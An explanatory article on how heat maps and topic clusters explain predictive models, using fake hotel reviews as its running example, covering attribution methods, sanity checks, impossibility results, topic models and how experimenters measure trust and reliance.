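# Heat maps and topic clusters as explanations of predictive models: what users can and cannot read from them

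## Two ways to show what a model relied on, and what it means to trust it well

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in a description of a case and returns an answer its user does not yet know, such as whether a hotel review is fake or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Developers fit the model to past cases whose answers they know, then apply it to new ones. The model's predictive features are the parts or properties of the input that it uses to make a prediction. These are mostly words in a text, regions of the image in a photograph, and entries such as age and occupation in a census record. Many current models combine so many features that nobody can follow the calculation by eye, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build displays that show people which features drove an answer.

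A local explanation gives the rationale for a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's overall logic (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). For example, "The word 'my' pushed this review towards 'deceptive'" is a local explanation, and "First-person words push reviews towards 'deceptive'" is a global one. Confusing the two leads to mistakes, because a word that counted heavily in one review may not occur in the next hundred, and a rule that holds for the model in general may have played no part in a particular prediction.

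Heat maps and topic clusters are two common displays. A heat map colours each feature of an input by its attribution score, a number that a method assigns to the feature to express its importance for one prediction. Researchers who work with images usually call it a saliency map. A topic is a probability distribution over words (or other features) that an algorithm learns from which of them occur together, and a topic cluster shows the most probable words, normally as a short list or cloud. A heat map is local because it applies to a single input, while a panel of topic clusters usually describes a whole collection of texts. Experimenters have tested heat maps on people far more often than topic clusters, so claims about how people use topic clusters have much less evidence behind them.

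### One kind of review, shown both ways

Fake hotel reviews are a convenient example because researchers have built both displays for them. The reviews come from a collection by Ott and colleagues that covers 20 Chicago hotels. The genuine ones appeared on TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the deceptive ones after imagining a stay. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) trained a linear classifier on 80% of 1,600 such reviews. A linear classifier is a model that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights to choose a label. The classifier labelled 87% of the remaining reviews correctly, while people without help managed 51%, about the same as random guessing.

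Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, give an example from a similar classifier. The reviewer gushes about a gorgeous room and promises to return. The classifier correctly predicts "deceptive", and the display colours the ten words with the largest weights. Words that the classifier associates with deceptive reviews are red, words that it associates with genuine ones are green, and darker shades show stronger associations. "Chicago" in the opening sentence is red, and so is every word of "I will be back" near the end.

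For the other display, Li, Cardie and Li (2013), in *TopicSpam*, fitted a topic model to 800 reviews from the same source. The model had one topic for deceptive reviews, one for truthful reviews, and others for general hotel vocabulary and the names and amenities of particular hotels. A user who opened the panel would see the most probable words under each label.

| Display | Towards "deceptive" | Towards "genuine" |
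|---|---|---|
| Heat map of one review (Lai and colleagues) | ask, back, be, Chicago, I, my, will | on, that, very |
| Topic clusters for the collection (Li and colleagues) | hotel, my, Chicago, will, room, very, visit, husband, city, experience | room, closing bracket, opening bracket, but, dollar sign, bathroom, location, night, walk, park |

"My", "Chicago" and "will" point to the same label in both rows, but "very" points towards genuine in the heat map and appears in the deceptive topic. Both displays can be right, because the rows describe two different models and a word is evidence only within the model that uses it. "Room" appears in both topic lists, so its presence in a list is not a reason to call a review fake.

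The heat map keeps each word in its place in the sentence, but the reader has to work out why the word counts. Lai and colleagues suggest that "Chicago" counts because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, where a real guest would name specific places, but the red highlighting doesn't show this. The topic list goes a little further, because "visit", "husband" and "city" beside "Chicago" suggest a theme, a trip described from the outside. Jiang, Powell and MacKay (2026) make this case for topics over single-word weights in *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses*, but they also found that some topics in their own model of hotel ratings were common in the reviews yet had little association with the rating. A panel that ranks topics by how often they occur would put those near the top, and a user could easily take them for what drove the prediction.

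Designers can also combine the two. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (2022) describes a text classifier that marks important words and groups sentences under topic word clouds, each with a class label.

### Three questions about a display

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. With the linear classifier, the match is close because the colours come straight from the weights, although the uncoloured words also enter the sum. A neural network has no such list of weights to copy, so a separate method has to produce the scores. Lai and colleagues note that different methods produce very different explanations of text classifiers, so one cannot assume that any given heat map is faithful. There is even more reason to doubt a topic panel if its topics are fitted to the texts alone, because the predictive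 model may not use those topics at all.

People can misread even a perfectly faithful heat map. They might believe, for instance, that "Chicago" is red because the reviewer got a fact about the city wrong. Experimenters often check understanding with an output prediction task, in which people guess what the model will answer. If people who saw the display guess better than people who did not, the first group has learned something about the model.

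Understanding a model does not guarantee that people will rely on it more wisely. Someone might predict every one of the classifier's answers without knowing which are true. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes Lai and Tan's experiment and finds that participants who saw a statement of the classifier's accuracy were better than those who saw heat maps at distinguishing cases where the classifier would outperform them from cases where they would outperform it. The paper presumes this is because the accuracy figure, unlike a heat map, contains information about how the model's answers correspond to the truth.

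### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is a user's belief about how reliable the model is, and reliance is what the user does with the model's answer. The distinction goes back to research on industrial automation, in particular *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which treated trust as an attitude that guides behaviour without fully determining it. A nurse may distrust an alarm but obey it because the rules require it, or trust it but ignore it because she is busy.

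Experimenters have often blurred trust and reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, contrast Lai and Tan's study with one by Cheng and colleagues (2019) on an algorithm for university admissions. Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of predictions that people followed, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and found that it did not change with the explanation. These results do not contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude. The two can also differ within a single experiment. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

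Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants to rate their agreement with statements about the system, then averaging the ratings. One widely used questionnaire has 12 items. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that researchers had asked people how confident they were in a decision, how much they trusted the system, and how much they thought they had relied on it. The last answer is a self-report, so it can differ from the reliance measured from a log of their decisions.

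Estimated accuracy is a more concrete measure. The experimenter asks people what share of the model's answers are right and compares their estimates with the real share. A finer version asks about individual cases. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), the experimenters count how often a person correctly predicted whether the model would get an image right, with separate counts for the images it got right and those it got wrong. The paper confusingly calls a score built from the two counts "reliance", though it measures what people expect of the model rather than whether they follow its advice.

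The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the final decision is correct, whether the correct answer came from the person or the model. When the answer is a number, such as a price, experimenters can instead measure how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's.

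Calibrated trust matches the model's real reliability, both overall and from case to case. If a model is right three times in four and a user believes this, the user's trust is calibrated overall, but they may still not know which answers to doubt. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the corresponding terms misuse and disuse for automation. Calibrating trust is different from increasing it, which is a common aim of research in this area. For example, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) drew on 200 papers about visualisations for trust in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Zhang and colleagues object that enhancing trust in an inferior model deceives its users.

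According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, typically by varying how trustworthy the system is and recording how much people rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance directly. Even among these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported the agreement rate, and neither measure alone shows whether people followed the model in the right cases.

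### Why more agreement can mean worse calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. Two people see its answers and decide each question for themselves. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the correct one.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 75) | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | 20 | 5 |
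| Agreement rate | 90% | 65% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 75 | 80 |

User A agrees with the model in 70 + 20 = 90 cases and decides correctly in 75, by accepting 70 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones. A would have scored the same by accepting every answer without reading it. User B agrees in only 65 cases but decides correctly in 60 + 20 = 80. B under-relies on the model more than A does, rejecting 15 right answers to A's 5, but over-relies on it far less, accepting 5 of the 25 wrong answers to A's 20. B's trust is better calibrated because B accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while A accepts 93% and 80%. Higher agreement therefore doesn't mean better calibration, and an experimenter who measured only agreement might call A's display the better one.

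Final accuracy is a better guide, but it can flatter a display too. Take someone who accepts a share *q* of the answers at random, without regard to whether they are right. If the model is right with probability *p*, this person's expected accuracy is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*.

When the model is right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive and accuracy rises with *q*. Anything that makes people accept the model's advice more often will then improve their decisions, even if they haven't learned when to accept it. With *p* = 0.75, random acceptance at B's rate of 65% gives 57.5 correct decisions in 100, so B could reach 80 only by telling cases apart. Random acceptance at A's rate of 90% gives 70, only 5 short of A's score.

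When Lai and Tan added a heat map to the predicted label, final accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.5%, and participants followed 78.7% of the predictions. The classifier was right 87% of the time, so by the formula, accepting its predictions at random at that rate would give about 71% accuracy. Participants did follow correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, but with the heat map this difference was not statistically significant. The heat map may have helped, but mostly by making people agree with the model more often. Zhang and colleagues interpret the study the same way, arguing that the model was so much more accurate than the people that any push towards it would improve their accuracy.

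The agreement rate can also mislead because people often agree with a model by coincidence. The table does not show what User A would have answered alone, and many of those 90 agreements might have happened without the model. Most experimenters now ask for two decisions. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), for example, participants judged a hotel review from its text alone, then decided again after seeing the model's advice with ten highlighted words. Researchers can then look only at cases where person and model first disagreed, and count how often the person switched. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that also account for correctness. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the model's right answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the model is wrong.

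Zhang and colleagues used the switch rate in an income-prediction task where the model was right on 75% of the trials and people alone on about 65%. Some participants saw the model's confidence, an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right, and they switched more often when it was high. Nine others saw a bar chart of attribution scores instead. They switched at about the same rate whether the model's confidence was high or low, much as people did with no explanation, though nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Showing the confidence did not improve final accuracy, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, who had no better answer to give when they rightly doubted it.

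## How a heat map is computed and what its colours leave out

A developer draws a heat map of a neural network's prediction by using a scoring method to produce attribution scores and a drawing rule to turn those scores into colours. Both involve choices that a user can't see in the finished picture.

In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for one class, such as its score for "deceptive", and *x*ᵢ is feature number *i* of the input *x*.

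### Scores from gradients

The gradient score of a feature is ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model with output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradients are the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. In a neural network, the gradients vary between inputs, and software can compute all of them for an input in one backward pass through the layers.

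Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the output equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although resetting *x* to 0 would lower the output by 1. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so it also gives *x* a score of zero.

Integrated gradients get round this with a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradients on the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

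*IG*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output would drop. The scores of all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property that researchers call completeness.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers scan for local patterns. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids *A*ᵏ, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

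map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares it out backwards. If *a*ⱼ is the activation of unit *j* and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit *k* in the next layer, the basic rule is

*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their contributions, so a unit with relevance 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions and denominators close to zero. In networks whose units only replace negative values with zero and add no constants, one basic version gives the same scores as gradient × input.

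### Scores from changing the input

Occlusion removes a feature *i* from the input *x* and records the change in the model's output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*). In an image, a developer might cover a patch with grey or a blurred copy. In text, the developer can delete a word or, as Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) describe in *ExSum*, set its embedding to zero. The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.

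LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by erasing random words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results. If *z*ᵢ is 1 when a copy keeps word *i* and 0 when it doesn't, LIME chooses a constant *b* and scores φᵢ to minimise

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *b* − Σᵢ φᵢ*z*ᵢ]²

The sum runs over the copies, and the weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The scores describe the straight-line approximation that best fits the model in that neighbourhood, but the fit may still be poor.

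Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To apply the idea here, imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *d* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. A 20-word review has more than a million subsets of words, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

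The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two common methods. The first replaces absent features with values from a reference input or distribution, and the second averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the features in *S*. The two methods give the same Shapley values in general only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

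### Attention weights

Many language models compute attention weights while making a prediction. These weights determine how much each position contributes to the network's representation of a word or a whole text. They are positive and add up to 1, so a developer can colour words with them without a separate scoring method. But in a network with many layers, each position soon holds a mixture of information from several words. There are also many sets of weights, so someone has to decide which to show or how to combine them.

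Researchers dispute whether these weights explain anything. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which Jain and Wallace constructed very different attention weights that left a model's predictions essentially unchanged. If two very different heat maps fit the same answer, it is hard to call either one the reason for it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model's actual weights played no part in its predictions. Attention weights record one step of the computation, but they don't establish that the answer depends on a highlighted word. To find that out, a developer has to change the word and run the model again.

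### Two words and two models

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly, as a small example shows.

Two imaginary models check a review for the words "Chicago" and "husband". Model A outputs 1 if both words are present, Model B outputs 1 if at least one is, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The review contains both words, so both models output 1.

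Occlusion deletes one word at a time. Model A's output then falls to 0, so each word scores 1. Model B's output stays at 1, because the other word is still there, so each word scores 0.

To compute the Shapley values, we add the words in each of the two possible orders. In model A, the first word added changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word comes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.5. In model B, the first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each word comes first in one order, so each again scores 0.5.

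Computing a gradient requires a formula that is also defined between 0 and 1. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the presence of the two words, we can use *x*₁*x*₂ for model A and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ for model B.

| Method | Model A (needs both words) | Model B (needs either word) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
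| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weight on all four versions of the review | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley map is the same for both models, so a reader can't tell from it whether deleting "Chicago" would change the answer. The occlusion map shows whether it would, but for model B the map is blank, even though the model responds only to these two words. LIME's scores can fall anywhere between those of Shapley and occlusion. They get closer to occlusion's as LIME puts less weight on the version with both words missing.

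Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this problem on artificial data whose labels follow AND and OR rules, so that they know which inputs matter. They report that in their earlier experiments every method they analysed missed some of the information needed for classification in at least some scenarios, and that many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero. They argue for also scoring pairs of features. In the example, one such score is the output with both words, minus the output with each word alone, plus the output with neither. This score is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them. However, a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs of words, and a heat map that colours single words cannot show their scores.

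Sarpong and Commey conclude that every scoring method depends on assumptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes a heat map also report how it was computed, including the reference input and what counted as an absent feature.

### From scores to colours

Readers who know what to look for can see some scoring choices in the heat map. With integrated gradients, any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, none of those pixels can receive any colour, even though the dark gap on the left side of a "3" helps distinguish it from an "8".

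The developer also has to decide what to do with negative scores. A display can show evidence for and against the class in two colours, as the hotel-review display did with red and green. Many displays instead drop the minus sign, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class looks the same as one that counted strongly for it. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against the class never appears.

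Raw gradients tend to produce speckled pictures. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

smoothed map = (1/*N*) Σₙ *E*(*x* + *g*ₙ)

Here *E* is the original scoring method, *g*ₙ is the noise in copy *n*, and *N* is the number of copies. The resulting map looks cleaner, but it shows average scores over similar images, which may differ from the scores for the actual image.

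A Grad-CAM heat map has to be enlarged because its grid is much coarser than the image. If the grid is 7 cells wide and the image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob, whose outline can look like a precise boundary even though it comes only from the blending.

Cut-offs also hide information. The hotel-review display coloured only the ten words with the largest weights, so the eleventh word looked as unimportant as a word with no weight, even if its weight was almost equal to the tenth's. Because the number of coloured words is fixed, a review with no strong evidence gets as many as a review full of it.

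Finally, the colour scale determines what the darkest shade means. Developers often divide every score by the largest absolute score in the same map. Suppose that two reviews receive these scores from the same model:

| Word | Review 1, score | Review 2, score | Colour value in both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1 |
| my | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| very | −0.005 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The scores in the second review are a hundred times larger, but the two maps have identical colours. A reader might conclude that "Chicago" was decisive in both, although it barely changed the output in the first. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge this defect in their own pictures, where they scaled each map to fill the range from 0 to 255. As they replaced more of a network's learned parameters with random numbers, the sum of the scores approached zero, but the colours stayed just as strong. Using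 a common scale for all maps, or printing the raw total beside each one, would show the difference.

### Does the map change when the model does?

It is hard to check whether a heat map is faithful, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues therefore set a minimum requirement. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

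They tested this in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks classified photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

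Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. In the parameter test, its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a model.

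With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so shapes from the image appear in the map whatever the network has learned. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily accept one from a network trained on random labels.

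Sundararajan and Taly had objected to an earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They attributed the apparent similarity of the maps to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted all the black pixels that the baseline had forced to zero. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, and even two random lists of positive numbers correlate above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero. With signs restored, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks fell to zero. This is a fair defence of the scores, but not of a display that drops the signs. Sundararajan and Taly also say that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

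Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images used in these checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one might both respond to it, and two similar maps could both be right. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. It passed this version of the test, as did ordinary gradients. A method can therefore fail a sanity check partly because of the task used.

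Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that bad maps can also do well on the test. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent result under SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. A network may also keep much of its old behaviour after some layers are randomised, because many image networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar too. They also blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient methods that had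 done better in the parameter test. They advise using the test only as pass or fail, and not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

Researchers still use the test but are now more cautious about how they measure similarity. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it along with a 2024 variant that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, though it still ranks pixels by absolute score.

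The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a heat map appears to depend on the model's learned weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared maps from a variant of LRP before and after. Their similarity was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but roughly 0.5 on SSIM. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in maps before and after full randomisation had a similarity of 0.963 on one measure, but the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A developer who reported only the 0.963 would have concluded that the map did not depend on the learned weights.

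I would not treat a pass as evidence of much.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A map can depend on the model and still not answer a user's question. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. A doctor may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a watermark. Both are asking what the model would do if one feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of scoring methods cannot, in general, answer such questions better than guessing.

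The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output (or average output) at the baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the model's output. Suppose two models each have a single feature, *x*, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model outputs *x*, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 0.75, then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing *x* slightly above 1 would raise the first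 model's output and lower the second's.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both, by adjusting what it does far away, where the baseline lies. Now suppose a user has some rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour from the score. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognising one kind, and specificity its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Then

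specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and no rule that uses only the score can improve on that trade-off.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow any chosen behaviour near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and the usual methods recover the behaviour of linear models correctly. Finally, the proof assumes that features vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. A feature that records whether a word is present has only two values, so the result does not carry over directly to a classifier that checks which words a review contains.

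It is also a worst-case result. The scores might be more reliable for the networks people actually train than for the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether a user could tell from the scores which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, and without strong extra knowledge a user cannot tell in advance which baseline is right.

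The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is too broad. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient does detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend altering the feature many times and recording the model's output, which is slow but answers the user's question directly. In one example with ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

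*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to rankings of features when some are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models may rely on either of two such features, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A developer who retrains a model on the same data may therefore get a different heat map without any error in the scoring method.

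### What a faithful map still leaves out

Even when the scores are exactly right, the map shows only where the important features are. A bright patch on a photograph of a bird could mean that the network responded to the colour of the feathers, their texture, the shape of the wing or a photographer's logo printed across the image. As with the red "Chicago", the user has to guess the reason. The map also doesn't show whether the model was right to rely on the patch. *qZACH-ViT*, for example, includes a smooth, orderly map of a retinal scan that the network misclassified.

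A heat map does not show how features combine. A sentiment classifier may treat "not" and "good" together as criticism, but with one colour per word, readers cannot tell whether either word would have affected the prediction without the other.

People are also tempted to generalise from one heat map to other inputs, and Zhou and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. They used SHAP to explain a sentiment classifier. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A user might reasonably infer that strongly positive words get high scores and that words like "for" don't affect the prediction.

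Zhou and colleagues turned such inferences into rules they could test on other sentences. Under one rule, any word more positive than "memorable" would score at least 0.48. It held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is little help because about 71% of all words score in that range. Another rule, that common function words score between −0.05 and 0.05, held only 64% of the time.

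Looking at more maps was of limited help. When Zhou and colleagues used ten examples to form rules about positive words and function words, only one of the methods they tried gave rules that were right more than 80% of the time. They then spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences, using software to adjust the range of scores each rule allowed. These rules were right 89.4% of the time on new sentences, but the ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen score would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time.

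## How topic clusters are computed and tied to a prediction

Heat maps of single predictions are a poor guide to how a model treats a whole collection of texts. Topic clusters are computed from the whole collection, but a topic model need not involve any prediction, so a developer has to connect the topics to the predictions. The developer can use the topics as the predictive model's inputs, compare them with a trained model's predictions, or fit them to a trained model's inputs and predictions together. Only the first method guarantees that a prediction depends on the topics.

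### Latent Dirichlet allocation

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) proposed the method that most others build on, usually called LDA. It treats each document as a mixture of topics. A hotel review might be 60% about the room, 30% about the location and 10% about the price. A topic about rooms would give "bathroom" a high probability and "subway" a low one. LDA outputs only these numbers, so a person has to supply names such as "room" and "location".

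The method assumes that documents arise by a simple random recipe:

1. Draw the document's topic shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. For each word position, draw a topic according to those shares.
3. Draw the word from that topic's word probabilities.

Nobody writes reviews like this, but a program can work backwards from the words to the topics and shares that would have made them likely. It has to approximate, because there are 36¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 36 topics to the words of a 100-word review.

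One approximation is Gibbs sampling, which *Communication-Free Parallel Supervised Topic Models* (2017) describes. The program gives every word a random topic, then goes through the collection again and again, choosing a new topic for one word at a time. In plain LDA, the probability of choosing topic *t* for word *w* in document *d* is proportional to

(*n*(*d*, *t*) + α) × (*n*(*t*, *w*) + β) / (*n*(*t*) + *W*β)

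Here *n*(*d*, *t*) is the number of other words in the document that are currently assigned to the topic, *n*(*t*, *w*) is the number of times this word is assigned to the topic elsewhere in the collection, *n*(*t*) is the number of words in the topic, and *W* is the size of the vocabulary. The constants α and β keep every probability above zero.

In one review, the word "view" appears alongside six words assigned to topic A and two assigned to topic B. Elsewhere, "view" makes up 0.5% of topic A and 3% of topic B. If we ignore the constants, topic A gets 6 × 0.005 = 0.03 and topic B gets 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so the program chooses B with probability two thirds. B is likelier even though more of the surrounding words belong to A, because "view" is six times as common in B. If enough of the other words in the review belonged to A, "view" would probably go to A too. After many passes, words that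 occur in the same documents tend to end up in the same topics.

The other common approximation, variational inference, replaces the exact probabilities with a simpler formula and adjusts that formula to match them as closely as possible. The program alternates between estimating the topics of each document and re-estimating the word probabilities of each topic. *Supervised Topic Models* (Blei and McAuliffe, 2010) notes that this finds only a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve but that may not be the best one.

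### Topics as the model's own inputs

The simplest way to predict from topics is to fit LDA, then give each document's topic shares to a linear model, so that each topic contributes its share times its weight. Suppose a positive total means "genuine" and a negative one means "deceptive", and a review has these shares:

| Topic | Share of the review | Weight towards "genuine" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
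| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.05 |

The model predicts "genuine", but the largest topic, topic 1, counts against that prediction. Topic 2 is half as large and supplies nearly all the support, yet a panel that sorts topics by share would put topic 1 at the top. The total is also so close to zero that logistic regression, the usual way to turn such a total into a probability, would give "genuine" a probability of only 51%. A list of topics without weights would show none of this. The common but unimportant hotel topics that Jiang and colleagues found are a milder case of the same problem.

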